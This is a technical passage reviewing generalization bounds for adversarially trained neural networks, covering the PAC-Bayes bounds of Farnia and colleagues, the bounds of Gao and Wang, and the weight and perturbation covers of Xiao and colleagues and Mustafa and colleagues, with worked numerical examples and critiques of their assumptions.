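For certifying a trained network, a surrogate bound has an advantage over a bound on the robust gap because the surrogate's training loss can be computed. A bound on the robust gap still needs the robust training loss, and replacing that with the loss under PGD could make the guarantee false. The surrogate guarantee covers every attack within the perturbation set, provided the surrogate never falls below the robust loss. The loss at the FGSM point does not meet this condition.

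Yin and colleagues defend their approach on these grounds and add that the surrogate should be close to the robust loss. Training only against PGD does not directly keep $\kappa(W)$ or the tree intervals small, so the surrogate loss may be near 1 even if the network is quite robust. Minimizing the surrogate itself can narrow this gap because it favours weights for which the guarantee is good, although it may also rule out robust networks that the surrogate cannot certify. Yin and colleagues' neural-network experiment does not test surrogate training, because they trained and evaluated the network with PGD.

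## Bounds that need the loss to be steep everywhere

Another substitute for the robust loss is the loss at the point a particular attack finds, which is easy to compute even for a deep network. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) proves PAC-Bayes bounds for this loss under three attacks. *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks* (Gao and Wang, 2021) bounds its Rademacher complexity under FGSM. Both results assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has norm at least some $\kappa>0$ at every possible input. As $\kappa$ goes to zero, both bounds go to infinity.

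### The theorem for a single gradient step

The fast gradient method (FGM) is the Euclidean version of FGSM. It moves $x$ by

$$\delta_w(x)=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x\ell(f_w(x),y)}{\|\nabla_x\ell(f_w(x),y)\|_2}.$$

The theorem of Farnia and colleagues covers networks whose activation function maps zero to zero, is 1-Lipschitz and has a 1-Lipschitz derivative. This allows tanh and ELU ($z$ for positive $z$ and $e^z-1$ for negative $z$) but excludes the ReLU. The training loss, as a function of the scores, must also be 1-Lipschitz and have a 1-Lipschitz gradient. The spectral norms of the layers must lie within a factor $M$ of their geometric mean, because these activations do not commute with scaling, so the proof cannot rebalance the layers. Finally, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input must have length at least $\kappa$ for every network in the class, every label and every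 point within $\varepsilon$ of a possible input.

Write

$$P=\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2,\qquad S=\sum_{i=1}^L\prod_{j\le i}\|W_j\|_2,\qquad C=\frac\varepsilon\kappa\,P\,S.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class then satisfies

$$R_0^{\mathrm{fgm}}(f)\le R_{n,\gamma}^{\mathrm{fgm}}(f)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,P^2(1+C)^2\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}+L\ln\frac{Ln\ln M}{\delta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

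Here $R_0^{\mathrm{fgm}}(f)$ is the error rate on new inputs after the FGM step, and $R_{n,\gamma}^{\mathrm{fgm}}(f)$ is the fraction of training examples whose margin after the step is at most $\gamma$. Apart from logarithms, the bound differs from the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound only in having $B+\varepsilon$ in place of $B$ and an extra factor $1+C$.

Later papers restate this theorem in different ways. In their PAC-Bayes work, Xiao and colleagues print $1+C$ without the square and allow ReLU networks. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, keep the original theorem's square and smooth activations. Without the square, the complexity term would grow only like $\sqrt{1+C}$.

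### Dividing by a small gradient

The PAC-Bayes argument adds noise to the weights and requires the scores at the attacked input to change by less than $\gamma/4$. Changing the weights also changes the attack, and an FGM attack can change a lot because FGM divides by the length of the gradient.

Suppose that $\varepsilon=0.1$ and that noise in the weights adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.02 to the gradient. A gradient of length 1 turns by about 1°, and the attacked point moves by 0.002. A gradient of length 0.01 turns by 63°, and the attacked point moves by 0.105, more than half the diameter of the perturbation set.

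Farnia and colleagues control this movement with a simple inequality. If at least one of two gradients $z$ and $z'$ has length $\kappa$ or more, then

$$\left\|\varepsilon\frac z{\|z\|}-\varepsilon\frac{z'}{\|z'\|}\right\|\le\frac{2\varepsilon}\kappa\,\|z-z'\|.$$

Only one gradient has to be long, so the noisy network does not need to satisfy the assumption. In the example, the inequality gives a bound of 0.004 for the long gradient and 0.4 for the short one. The bound of 0.4 gives no information, because no two points of the perturbation set are more than 0.2 apart.

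The proof next bounds how much the noise can change the gradient itself. With $u_i=\|U_i\|_2/\|W_i\|_2$ for the relative size of the noise on layer $i$, and $u_i\le1/L$, the change is at most

$$e^2P\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(u_i+\|x\|_2\prod_{j\le i}\|W_j\|_2\sum_{j\le i}u_j\Big).$$

The gradient is a product of weight matrices and activation slopes. Noise changes the matrices directly, which gives the standalone $u_i$, and it changes the slopes by shifting each unit's input, which gives the rest.

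This step fails for the ReLU because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Take the score $\rho(x_1)+\rho(\tau x_1+x_2)$ at the input $(1,0)$. Its gradient is $(1,0)$ for small negative $\tau$ and $(1+\tau,1)$ for small positive $\tau$. An arbitrarily small change in the weights can thus turn the attack direction by about 45°, even though the gradient's norm is always at least 1. A lower bound on the gradient is therefore not enough for this proof to cover ReLU networks.

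For smooth activations, the two bounds combine into

$$\|f_{w+u}(x+\delta_{w+u})-f_w(x+\delta_w)\|_2\le e(B+\varepsilon)P\sum_iu_i+P\,\|\delta_{w+u}-\delta_w\|_2.$$

Without a lower bound on the gradient, the last term could be as large as $2\varepsilon P$ no matter how small the noise is, which is the same obstacle as for the robust loss. The lower bound $\kappa$ makes this term shrink in proportion to the noise, so reducing the noise by a factor of about $1+C$ is enough to meet the $\gamma/4$ condition. This reduction multiplies the Kullback–Leibler divergence by about $(1+C)^2$.

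### How large the extra factor gets

For three layers of spectral norm 2, $P=8$ and $S=2+4+8=14$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives $C=11.2/\kappa$.

| $\kappa$ | $C$ | Complexity term multiplied by | Examples needed to offset it, multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 149 |
| 0.01 | 1,120 | 1,121 | 1.26 million |
| tends to 0 | tends to ∞ | tends to ∞ | tends to ∞ |

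The value 8 is the best possible here because the loss is 1-Lipschitz and the network can stretch distances by at most $P$. In general $\kappa\le P$, so $C\ge\varepsilon S$ for any data. For ten layers of norm 2, $\varepsilon S$ is about 205.

Farnia and colleagues point out that the adversarial part of the bound vanishes if the spectral norms are small enough. But for a fixed $\kappa$, the norms cannot be arbitrarily small, because no network with $P < \kappa$ satisfies the assumption.

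### Many steps, or a penalty on distance

The projected gradient method (PGM) is the Euclidean version of PGD, with $r$ normalized gradient steps of length $\alpha$. For this attack, Farnia and colleagues replace $C$ with

$$C_{\mathrm{pgm}}=\frac\alpha\kappa PS\,\frac{1-q^r}{1-q},\qquad q=\frac{2\alpha}\kappa PS.$$

Their experiments used 15 steps with $\alpha=2\varepsilon/15$. For the three-layer network and $\kappa=1$, these settings give a $q$ of about 3 and a $C_{\mathrm{pgm}}$ of about 10 million.

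The formula gives too small a value because the proof leaves out a term. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so any distance between the two attacks carries over and the new step adds to it, but the proof includes only the added distance. Including the carried-over distance replaces the fraction with $((1+q)^r-1)/q$, and $C_{\mathrm{pgm}}$ becomes $((1+q)^r-1)/2$, or about 510 million in the example.

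A linear score is a counterexample to the printed formula. With such a score, many small steps lead to the same point as one FGM step, so the two attacks are equally sensitive to the weights, but the printed $C_{\mathrm{pgm}}$ goes to zero as the steps become smaller and more numerous. Farnia and colleagues also remark that for $q<1$ the bound stays within a constant factor of the FGM bound for any number of steps, but with the missing term restored, that factor grows exponentially in $r$ at a fixed step length.

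Their third attack comes from Wasserstein risk minimization (WRM), a training method that guards against small shifts of the whole data distribution. It has no fixed radius. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to maximize

$$\ell(f(x+\delta),y)-\frac\lambda2\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

If $\lambda$ exceeds $PS$, an upper bound on how fast the gradient of the loss can change, this objective has a single peak that moves smoothly with the weights. The extra factor is then $1+PS/(\lambda-PS)$, which does not contain $\kappa$. WRM does not normalize the gradient, so a small gradient produces a short move.

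The condition on $\lambda$ restricts the theorem to weak attacks. At the peak, $\lambda\delta$ equals the gradient of the loss, whose length is at most $P$, so the attack moves the input by at most $P/\lambda<1/S$. The limit $1/S$ is 0.071 for the three-layer network and about 0.0005 for ten layers of spectral norm 2.

### Can the loss be steep everywhere?

With cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident in the correct class, which is usually the goal of training. Let $p_y$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Dividing cross-entropy by $\sqrt2$ makes it 1-Lipschitz, and its gradient then has length at most $(1-p_y)P$. A three-layer network that is 99.99% confident in the correct class at even one input therefore has $\kappa\le0.0008$ and $C\ge14{,}000$.

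A change of loss in the analysis removes this part of the problem. Cross-entropy equals $\ln(1+e^g)$, where

$$g=\ln\sum_{k\ne y}e^{f_k(x)}-f_y(x),$$

and its gradient is $(1-p_y)\nabla_xg$. FGM and PGM normalize the gradient, so the positive factor $1-p_y$ cancels and both losses lead to the same attack. The function $g/\sqrt2$ meets the theorem's smoothness conditions, and its gradient with respect to the scores has length at least $1/\sqrt2$, however confident the network is. One can therefore apply the theorem with $g/\sqrt2$ and measure $\kappa$ on that function, even if the network was trained on cross-entropy.

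This does not help where the scores themselves are flat. If every ReLU unit in a layer is inactive, the gradient is exactly zero and gives FGM no direction for its step. The original theorem excludes ReLU networks, but smooth units can also have slopes close to zero. A tanh unit with input 5 has slope 0.00018, and an ELU unit with input −10 has slope 0.000045. The gradient is also zero at any peak or valley of $g$ near a possible input.

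A steep loss is also undesirable in a robust classifier. An attacker who moves an input a short distance $\varepsilon$ along a gradient of length $\kappa$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\kappa$. Adversarial training penalizes this increase and so tends to flatten the loss around the training data, which makes the bound looser.

Farnia and colleagues checked the assumption by plotting the gradient lengths at the CIFAR-10 training images for AlexNet with limited spectral norms, and concluded that the plot "suggests" the assumption holds for such networks. This is weak evidence, because any finite set of nonzero lengths has a positive minimum, while the theorem needs a single value of $\kappa$ that works for every network in the class, every label and every point near a possible input.

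### A guarantee against one attack

A small gradient can cause a real jump in the FGM loss, so the difficulty is not only in the proof. Consider the two-layer network

$$f(x)=2\tanh(x/2)-a\tanh(x)$$

at $x=0$, with label $+1$ and $\varepsilon=1$. Its slope at zero is $1-a$. For $a=1.01$ the slope is $-0.01$, so FGM moves right and finds a score of $0.155$, which is still correct. For $a=0.99$ FGM moves left and finds $-0.170$, an error. The lowest score in the perturbation set hardly changes: it is $-0.155$ in one case and $-0.170$ in the other, and both times it lies at $x=-1$.

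Here the loss at the FGM point is less stable than the robust loss, because the point reached by a single gradient step can jump as the weights change, while the minimum over the perturbation set changes continuously. Xiao and colleagues' later PAC-Bayes proof bounds the robust margin and does not need $\kappa$.

With $a=1.01$, FGM also misses the error at $x=-1$, so the FGM error rate on new data can be small while the robust error rate is high. A practical advantage of the theorem is that anyone can compute the training term exactly by running the named attack on the training set. Evaluators have since moved to stronger combinations of attacks, such as the four in AutoAttack, but the theorem does not cover these.

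### Low-rank networks under FGSM

Gao and Wang use the ranks of the weight matrices as well as their spectral norms. The main idea, as Gao describes it in *Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models*, is that a network with a low-rank weight matrix is a shallow network followed by a Lipschitz function of a few variables. If a weight matrix has rank $k$, its output lies in a $k$-dimensional space, so all later layers together act as one function of $k$ numbers. The complexity of that function depends on $k$ and on how fast the function can change, but not on how many layers compute it. Gao therefore obtains a bound with no explicit dependence on depth and a better dependence on width than earlier results.

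The method needs a small $k$ because the logarithm of the covering number for Lipschitz functions of $k$ variables grows like $(1/\zeta)^k$ as the scale $\zeta$ shrinks. Halving $\zeta$ doubles this logarithm for $k=1$ but multiplies it by 1,024 for $k=10$. Trained weight matrices often have a few large singular values and many small ones, which does not make them low-rank.

Gao and Wang also prove that the complexity under attack is never below the ordinary complexity. Their experiments on synthetic data agree with the independence from depth. Gao adds that weight normalization can limit the effect of the attack.

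According to Xiao and colleagues, the analysis requires $|\nabla\ell(f(x),y)|\ge\kappa$ throughout the domain, and $\kappa$ appears in the denominator of the final bound. For FGSM in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attack is stable only if every coordinate of the gradient stays away from zero, because a sign change in one tiny coordinate moves the attacked point by $2\varepsilon$. A lower bound on the gradient's length does not prevent this. A CIFAR-10 network would have to respond measurably to each of 3,072 pixel values at every input. A single pixel that has no effect on the network's output, such as one in a corner of the image, violates this condition.

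### Spectral normalization in practice

The bound led Farnia and colleagues to limit the spectral norm of every layer during adversarial training. After each update they replace $W$ with

$$\frac{W}{\max(1,\|W\|_2/\beta)},$$

which leaves the matrix alone if its spectral norm is at most $\beta$ and otherwise scales it down to $\beta$. They estimate the norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $W$ and its transpose. The weights change little between updates, so one iteration per update is enough.

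They tested 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each combination, they used 500 validation images to choose $\beta$ from four to six values. The Euclidean attacks had a radius of 5% of the average input length, or about 2.44 on CIFAR-10 as they scaled it. They used no other regularization in the main comparison. Among the 32 combinations that involved adversarial training, spectral normalization raised test accuracy in 27 and left it unchanged, to the nearest percentage point, in the other five.

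| CIFAR-10 network and training attack | Training accuracy, without → with | Test accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, FGM, $\ell_2$ | 98% → 93% | 54% → 63% |
| AlexNet, PGM, $\ell_2$ | 99% → 92% | 50% → 62% |
| AlexNet with ELU, PGM, $\ell_2$ | 98% → 88% | 53% → 61% |
| ResNet, PGM, $\ell_2$ | 99% → 100% | 49% → 55% |
| Inception, PGM, $\ell_\infty$ | 98% → 62% | 48% → 56% |

A smaller generalization gap does not always mean a much better classifier. For Inception, the gap fell by 44 points, from 50 to 6, but 36 of those points came from lower training accuracy. On MNIST, where most networks already generalized well under attack, the gains were mostly small.

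Farnia and colleagues also compared regularizers on AlexNet under PGM. Validation accuracy was 48% without regularization, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalization, 55% with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalization. They tuned $\beta$ but report only one setting each for dropout and weight decay, so the comparison favours their method.

A more informative test held the nominal limit at $\beta=1.6$ and compared two ways of enforcing it. An earlier method normalizes the convolution kernel instead of the whole convolution, so a layer's true spectral norm can exceed the limit. With that method, the two convolutional layers ended with norms of 7.72 and 7.45, and validation accuracy was 55%. Normalizing the whole convolution gave both layers a norm of 1.60 and raised accuracy to 60%. This supports the view that the actual spectral norms matter, at least for this network.

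These gains do not depend on the theorem. Farnia and colleagues measured them directly, and several of the networks and attacks, including ReLU networks and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, fall outside the theorem's assumptions. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues also contains the product of spectral norms, so it would motivate the same regularizer. Testing the part specific to this theorem would require varying the smallest gradient while holding the spectral norms fixed, which these experiments do not do.

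The theorem's bound is also too large to be useful for networks like these, although Farnia and colleagues report that normalization tightened the FGM and PGM bounds by a factor of about $10^5$. For five layers of spectral norm 1.6 and width 100, with $\varepsilon=2.44$ and 50,000 examples, $C$ is about 62 even with the largest possible $\kappa$. No margin can exceed $\sqrt2(B+\varepsilon)P$, so the complexity term is at least 22 for any useful $\gamma$, even with all logarithms and constants set to 1. The constant in the proof is above 4,000.

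## Deep networks: covering the weights or covering the perturbations

Two results bound the true robust loss of networks with any number of layers, without a surrogate loss or a lower limit on the gradient. Xiao and colleagues build a finite cover of the weight matrices. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, replace the perturbation set with a finite grid. Both proofs start from the same inequality, but covering the weights introduces a factor that grows with the number of weights, while covering the perturbations introduces one that grows with the input dimension. Each paper describes its bound as the first for deep networks. Mustafa and colleagues published theirs in July 2022, and Xiao and colleagues released a preprint the same year and the journal version in June 2026.

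### One input for two networks

Xiao and colleagues compare two networks at the same input, which they call an intermediate adversarial example, rather than comparing each at its own worst input.

Fix an example $(x,y)$ and a perturbation set that is closed and bounded. Let $g_1(x')$ and $g_2(x')$ be the losses of the two networks at the input $x'$ with label $y$, and suppose both are continuous. The lemma states that some point $\bar x$ of the perturbation set satisfies

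$$\Big|\max_{x'}g_1(x')-\max_{x'}g_2(x')\Big|\le|g_1(\bar x)-g_2(\bar x)|.$$

For the proof, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be points where $g_1$ and $g_2$ reach their maxima, and suppose first that $g_1(x_1)\ge g_2(x_2)$. Since $x_2$ maximizes $g_2$, we have $g_2(x_1)\le g_2(x_2)$, and therefore

$$0\le g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\le g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_1).$$

So $\bar x=x_1$ works. If $g_2(x_2)$ is the larger maximum, the same argument with the networks exchanged gives $\bar x=x_2$.

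The lemma is the textbook inequality $|\max g_1-\max g_2|\le\max|g_1-g_2|$, plus the fact that $\bar x$ can always be the worst input of the network with the larger robust loss. Awasthi and colleagues had already used the same comparison for two-layer networks. The comparison also works for deep networks because it needs no formula for the worst input.

Take the scores $wx$ on the real line with $|w|\le M$, label $+1$ and $|x|\le B$. At $x=1$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the slope $w_1=0.1$ has its worst input at $0.9$, with score $0.09$. The slope $w_2=-0.1$ has its worst input at $1.1$, with score $-0.11$. The worst-case scores differ by $0.20$. The second classifier does worse, so $\bar x=1.1$, and the two scores there differ by $0.22$, which is indeed at least $0.20$. In general,

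$$\Big|\min_{x'}w_1x'-\min_{x'}w_2x'\Big|\le|w_1-w_2|\,|\bar x|\le|w_1-w_2|(B+\varepsilon).$$

A grid of $\lceil M(B+\varepsilon)/\zeta\rceil$ slopes therefore covers the worst-case scores at scale $\zeta$. With $M=B=1$ and $\zeta=\varepsilon=0.1$, this takes 11 slopes, compared with 10 without an attacker.

For the earlier pair of weight vectors in 3,072 dimensions, the comparison at $\bar x$ lowers the bound on the difference in worst-case scores from about 3.5 to $0.011\times1.74\approx0.019$.

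### Replacing the weights one layer at a time

For a deep network $f$, let $\|W_j\|_F\le M_j$, and choose $\hat W_j$ from a finite list so that $\|W_j-\hat W_j\|_F\le\delta_j$. Let $\hat f$ be the network with matrices $\hat W_1,\dots,\hat W_L$. The lemma reduces the difference between the robust losses of $f$ and $\hat f$ to a difference between their ordinary losses at $\bar x$. If the loss changes by at most $c$ times the Euclidean change in the scores, we only need to bound $\|f(\bar x)-\hat f(\bar x)\|_2$.

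Xiao and colleagues exchange one matrix at a time. Let $f^{(j)}$ use the listed matrices in its first $j$ layers and the original ones above, so that $f^{(0)}=f$ and $f^{(L)}=\hat f$. Then

$$f(\bar x)-\hat f(\bar x)=\sum_{j=1}^L\big(f^{(j-1)}(\bar x)-f^{(j)}(\bar x)\big).$$

The networks $f^{(j-1)}$ and $f^{(j)}$ differ only in layer $j$. The layers below send $\bar x$ to a vector of length at most $(B+\varepsilon)\prod_{k<j}M_k$. Changing layer $j$ moves its output by at most $\delta_j$ times that length, and the layers above stretch the change by at most $\prod_{k>j}M_k$. Write $A=(B+\varepsilon)\prod_jM_j$. Adding the $L$ changes gives

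$$\|f(\bar x)-\hat f(\bar x)\|_2\le A\sum_{j=1}^L\frac{\delta_j}{M_j}.$$

For three layers with $M_j=2$, $\delta_j=0.01$ and $B+\varepsilon=1$, the bound is $8\times0.015=0.12$.

The point $\bar x$ still depends on both networks, but the calculation uses only the length of $\bar x$, so it holds at every point the attacker could choose.

This freedom has a price. A list that works for all inputs must approximate every entry of every matrix. A ball of radius $M_j$ in the space of $h_j\times h_{j-1}$ matrices has a cover at distance $\delta_j$ with at most

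$$\left(\frac{3M_j}{\delta_j}\right)^{h_jh_{j-1}}$$

members, where $h_j$ is the number of units in layer $j$ and $h_0=d$. The logarithm is proportional to the number of entries. For a linear score with 1,000 weights and a relative accuracy of 0.1, it is about 3,400, and for a million weights about 3.4 million. Maurey sparsification, which uses the fixed data, gave about 760 and 1,450 in the comparable example.

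### The upper bound

Let $m=\sum_jh_jh_{j-1}$ be the number of weights. Choosing $\delta_j=M_j\zeta/(LcA)$ divides the permitted error $\zeta$ equally among the layers, and the covering number of the robust losses satisfies

$$\ln N(\zeta)\le m\ln\frac{3LcA}\zeta.$$

Dudley's integral then gives a bound on the adversarial Rademacher complexity. The robust loss of any network in the class differs from that of the all-zero network by at most $cA$, so the integral runs up to $cA$:

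$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal G^{\mathrm{rob}})\le\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^{cA}\sqrt{m\ln\frac{3LcA}\zeta}\,d\zeta\le12\,cA\sqrt{\frac{m(\ln(3L)+1)}n}.$$

Xiao and colleagues state the result for networks with one output as

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal G^{\mathrm{rob}})\le24\,c\,(B+\varepsilon)\prod_{j=1}^LM_j\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(3L)}n}.$$

(Their printed calculation integrates over twice the necessary range and arrives at 48, but the shorter integral shows that 24 is enough for $L\ge2$.) If no layer has more than $h$ units and $d\le h$, then $m\le Lh^2$ and the bound is of order

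$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{L\ln L}\,\prod_jM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

The condition $d\le h$ matters because even a narrow network for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 weights per unit in its first layer. The bound therefore depends on the input dimension even when $\varepsilon$ is a Euclidean radius. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $B+\varepsilon$ also becomes $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Xiao and colleagues prove another version in which $M_j$ bounds the largest $\ell_1$ norm of a row. The attack adds no dimension factor to this version, but $\sqrt m$ remains.

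For $K$ classes and the ramp loss, they use $c=2/\gamma$, so the constant becomes $48/\gamma$. The number of classes enters only through the size and norm of the last matrix.

The theorem needs no assumption about how the attacker searches or how steep the loss is. The remaining conditions are mild:

- The loss is Lipschitz in the scores, and it is also bounded if the complexity is to give a bound on the robust gap.
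- The activation function is Lipschitz and maps zero to zero, as the ReLU does.
- The inputs have bounded length, and the perturbation set is closed and bounded.

Xiao and colleagues also assume that the class of robust losses contains the zero function. With the ramp loss, this requires a network with robust margin at least $\gamma$ on every training example. The assumption is unnecessary for the proof, because we can subtract the loss of the all-zero network from every loss. The shifted class contains the zero function, and its Rademacher complexity is the same because the random signs average to zero.

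The limits $M_j$ must also be fixed before training, but Xiao and colleagues suggest setting $M_j=\|W_j\|$ for the trained network. One can justify this choice by applying the theorem to a grid of possible limits, as in the PAC-Bayes proof. This loosens the bound slightly.

### For a bounded loss, the norms belong in a logarithm

The upper bound multiplies the square root of a parameter count by a product of norms. With the ramp loss, the same cover gives a smaller bound. Two ramp losses never differ by more than 1, so Dudley's integral can stop at 1 instead of $cA$. The complexity term in the bound on the robust error is then

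$$2\,\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal G^{\mathrm{rob}})\le24\sqrt{\frac{m\big(\ln(3LcA)+1\big)}n}.$$

This is at least as good as the stated bound whenever $cA\ge1$, which holds for every useful $\gamma$ because no margin can exceed $\sqrt2A$.

A small MNIST network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs has 89,400 weights. With $n=60{,}000$, $B=10$, $\varepsilon=1$, $\gamma=1$ and $M_j=2$, the bound with the norms outside the logarithm gives a complexity term of about 15,000, and the version with the norms inside gives about 85. Raising each $M_j$ to 20 increases these values to about 15 million and 115. Both bounds are vacuous, and reducing 85 to 1 would require about 430 million examples.

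For the ramp loss, the weight cover shows that parameter counting still gives a generalization bound under attack, as long as the norms are finite. It does not show that small norms can compensate for a large number of weights, because that would require a bound without the factor $\sqrt m$.

### A lower bound without width or depth

Xiao and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for everything except $h\sqrt{L\ln L}$. For some activation function and some dataset, the worst-case scores have complexity of order at least

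$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\prod_jM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

The lower-bound proof uses the identity as the activation function, which makes the network linear. A similar construction works for the ReLU. Let all $n$ inputs equal one vector $x$ of length $B$, with label $-1$ and a Euclidean attack. Let the first layer have a single nonzero row of length $M_1$ in the direction of $x$, and let every later matrix have a single nonzero entry $M_j$, placed so that the signal passes through. The attacker moves $x$ outward and raises the score to $A$, so the worst-case signed score is $-A$. For random signs with sum $v$, this network contributes $A|v|$ when $v$ is negative, and the zero network contributes 0 otherwise. Since $\mathbb E|v|\ge\sqrt{n/2}$, the complexity is at least $A/(2\sqrt{2n})$.

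Any bound for the scores must therefore include the product of norms. This is consistent with the logarithm in the ramp-loss bound, because the ramp loss cuts off large scores. As with linear classifiers, the lower bound does not imply a large robust gap. It also leaves open whether the factor $h\sqrt{L\ln L}$ reflects the complexity of deep networks under attack or only the method of proof.

### A grid over the perturbation set

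Mustafa and colleagues apply the standard covering argument to an enlarged dataset. Their proof replaces each perturbation set with a finite grid and treats every grid point around every training input as an additional training input. The enlarged dataset is the same for all networks, so a cover built on fixed inputs works again.

Two losses can agree at every grid point, yet their robust losses differ by 1 if one of them has a narrow spike of height 1 between two grid points. Mustafa and colleagues therefore assume that changing the perturbation changes the loss by at most $\lambda$ times the size of the change. If every perturbation is within $\zeta/(2\lambda)$ of a grid point, moving to the nearest grid point changes the loss by at most $\zeta/2$. A cover of the ordinary losses at scale $\zeta/2$ on the enlarged dataset then covers the robust losses at scale $\zeta$, again because $|\max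 g_1-\max g_2|\le\max|g_1-g_2|$.

For a Euclidean attack and the ramp loss, the Lipschitz condition holds with $\lambda=2\prod_i\|W_i\|_2/\gamma$. It therefore follows from the limits on the weights and isn't an extra assumption for these networks. Covering the weights requires no such constant, because it doesn't involve moving an input.

The cover on the enlarged dataset must be accurate at every point, because an attacker would choose the one grid point where the approximation is bad, and an average over millions of points would hide that error. Mustafa and colleagues use an existing covering bound for deep networks that measures the largest error over the dataset. The logarithm of the covering number grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so the grid can be enormous without making the bound too large.

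With an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1, $\zeta=0.1$ and $\lambda=16$ in that norm, the grid needs 32 values per coordinate. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so the grid has $32^{784}$ points, or about $10^{1180}$, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 2,700.

Let $s_i$ limit the spectral norm of $W_i$, and let $a_i$ limit $\|W_i\|_{2,1}$. (For the last layer, $a_L$ limits the Frobenius norm and $s_L$ the length of the longest row.) For a Euclidean attack, the complexity term in the bound on the robust error is at most a constant times

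$$\frac{L(B+\varepsilon)\prod_is_i}{\gamma\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{a_i^2}{s_i^2}}\;\ln n\;\sqrt{\ln(Qn)+d\ln(6\varepsilon\lambda n)}.$$

Here $Q$ grows polynomially with the widths, the norms and $n$. The term $d\ln(6\varepsilon\lambda n)$ comes from the grid. Since $\lambda$ contains the product of the spectral norms, $d\ln\lambda$ contains $d\sum_i\ln s_i$. If every spectral norm is 2, this term is about $0.7\,Ld$, so the last square root is at least of order $\sqrt{Ld}$. Xiao and colleagues later tried to remove this factor, which they also describe as $\sqrt{Ld}$, and the width factor of the weight cover. If every spectral norm is 1, the dependence on $d$ remains but the $\sqrt L$ disappears.

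Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $B+\varepsilon$ becomes $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so the dimension enters twice. Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge that this is wasteful for linear classifiers, where their method gives a dependence of $d$ but the exact formula for the worst input gives $\sqrt d$. But their bound grows only logarithmically with the number of classes, and they prefer it to the earlier linear bounds when there are more than about $\sqrt d$ classes.

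### Both bounds for one small network

For the MNIST network with $n=60{,}000$, $B=10$, $\varepsilon=\gamma=1$, spectral norms of 2 and the unspecified constants set to 1, the logarithm in the perturbation cover is about 31 without the grid and 12,200 with it. The grid raises the square root of this logarithm from 5.6 to 111, which makes the bound about 20 times larger. The weight cover has the factor $\sqrt{m\ln(3L)}\approx443$, about 256 times the factor $\sqrt L$ in the standard peeling bound.

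These extra factors multiply different norms, so comparing 20 with 256 doesn't show which bound is smaller. The table gives the full factor multiplying $(B+\varepsilon)\prod_i\|W_i\|_2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, with leading constants set to 1. The middle row relies on a small change to the proof. The layer-by-layer replacement only needs a limit on how much each matrix can stretch a vector, so $M_j$ can bound the spectral norm if the matrix covers also use that norm.

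| Method | One nonzero row per matrix | All singular values equal |
|---|---|---|
| Weight cover, Frobenius norms | 443 | 140,000 |
| Weight cover, spectral norms | 443 | 443 |
| Perturbation cover | 6,300 | 520,000 |

The weight cover is smaller in both cases. As depth grows, the perturbation cover becomes smaller relative to the Frobenius version of the weight cover. If all singular values are equal, each further layer of 100 units multiplies the product of Frobenius norms by an extra factor of 10, and with four layers the perturbation cover is the smaller one. The perturbation cover can be smaller than the spectral version only for very wide networks whose weights have a simple structure. With one nonzero row per matrix, this requires more than roughly 3,900 units per hidden layer.

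### Rotations, shears and smooth losses

The grid can also cover attacks that are not additive. Mustafa and colleagues allow any transformation that is Lipschitz in its parameter, and work out the case of rotating or shearing an image. A $2\times2$ matrix maps each pixel of the new image to a location in the old one, and the new value is a weighted average of the nearest old pixels. The attacker chooses only the four matrix entries, so the grid term has a factor of 4 in place of $d$. For MNIST-like images and the small network, the last square root falls from 111 to about 12, even though the Lipschitz constant is much larger.

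In one step of their proof, Mustafa and colleagues assume that the transformed image has at most four times the Euclidean norm of the original. But their parameter set limits only the size of the matrix entries, so it includes matrices that magnify the image. Magnifying a single bright pixel tenfold on a $32\times32$ image can multiply the norm by 6.7. Limiting the attacker to rotations and moderate shears avoids the problem.

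The weight cover extends easily to attacks that transform the image, although Mustafa and colleagues write that it is unclear how to extend earlier methods to them. The intermediate adversarial example lemma holds for any closed and bounded perturbation set, so the only change needed is to replace $B+\varepsilon$ with the greatest length of a transformed image. The resulting bound does not depend on the number of parameters the attacker controls.

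Their last result gives a faster rate when the robust training loss is small. It replaces the ramp with the smooth loss $1-3t^2+2t^3$, where $t$ is the margin divided by $\gamma$, for $t$ between 0 and 1. This loss flattens out as it approaches zero. At $t=0.99$ it is about 0.0003 and its slope in $t$ is 0.06, while the ramp still has slope 1. Among networks with small robust loss, the loss therefore varies less than the scores do, and the class is effectively less complex. Up to logarithms, the bound has the form

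$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\le R_n^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)+O\left(\sqrt{R_n^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\,\frac{V}{n}}+\frac{V}{n}\right),$$

where $V$ contains the squared norms, the depth and the grid term. If the robust training loss is zero, only $V/n$ remains. For $V/n=0.01$, that is a term of order 0.01, compared with 0.1 at the usual rate.

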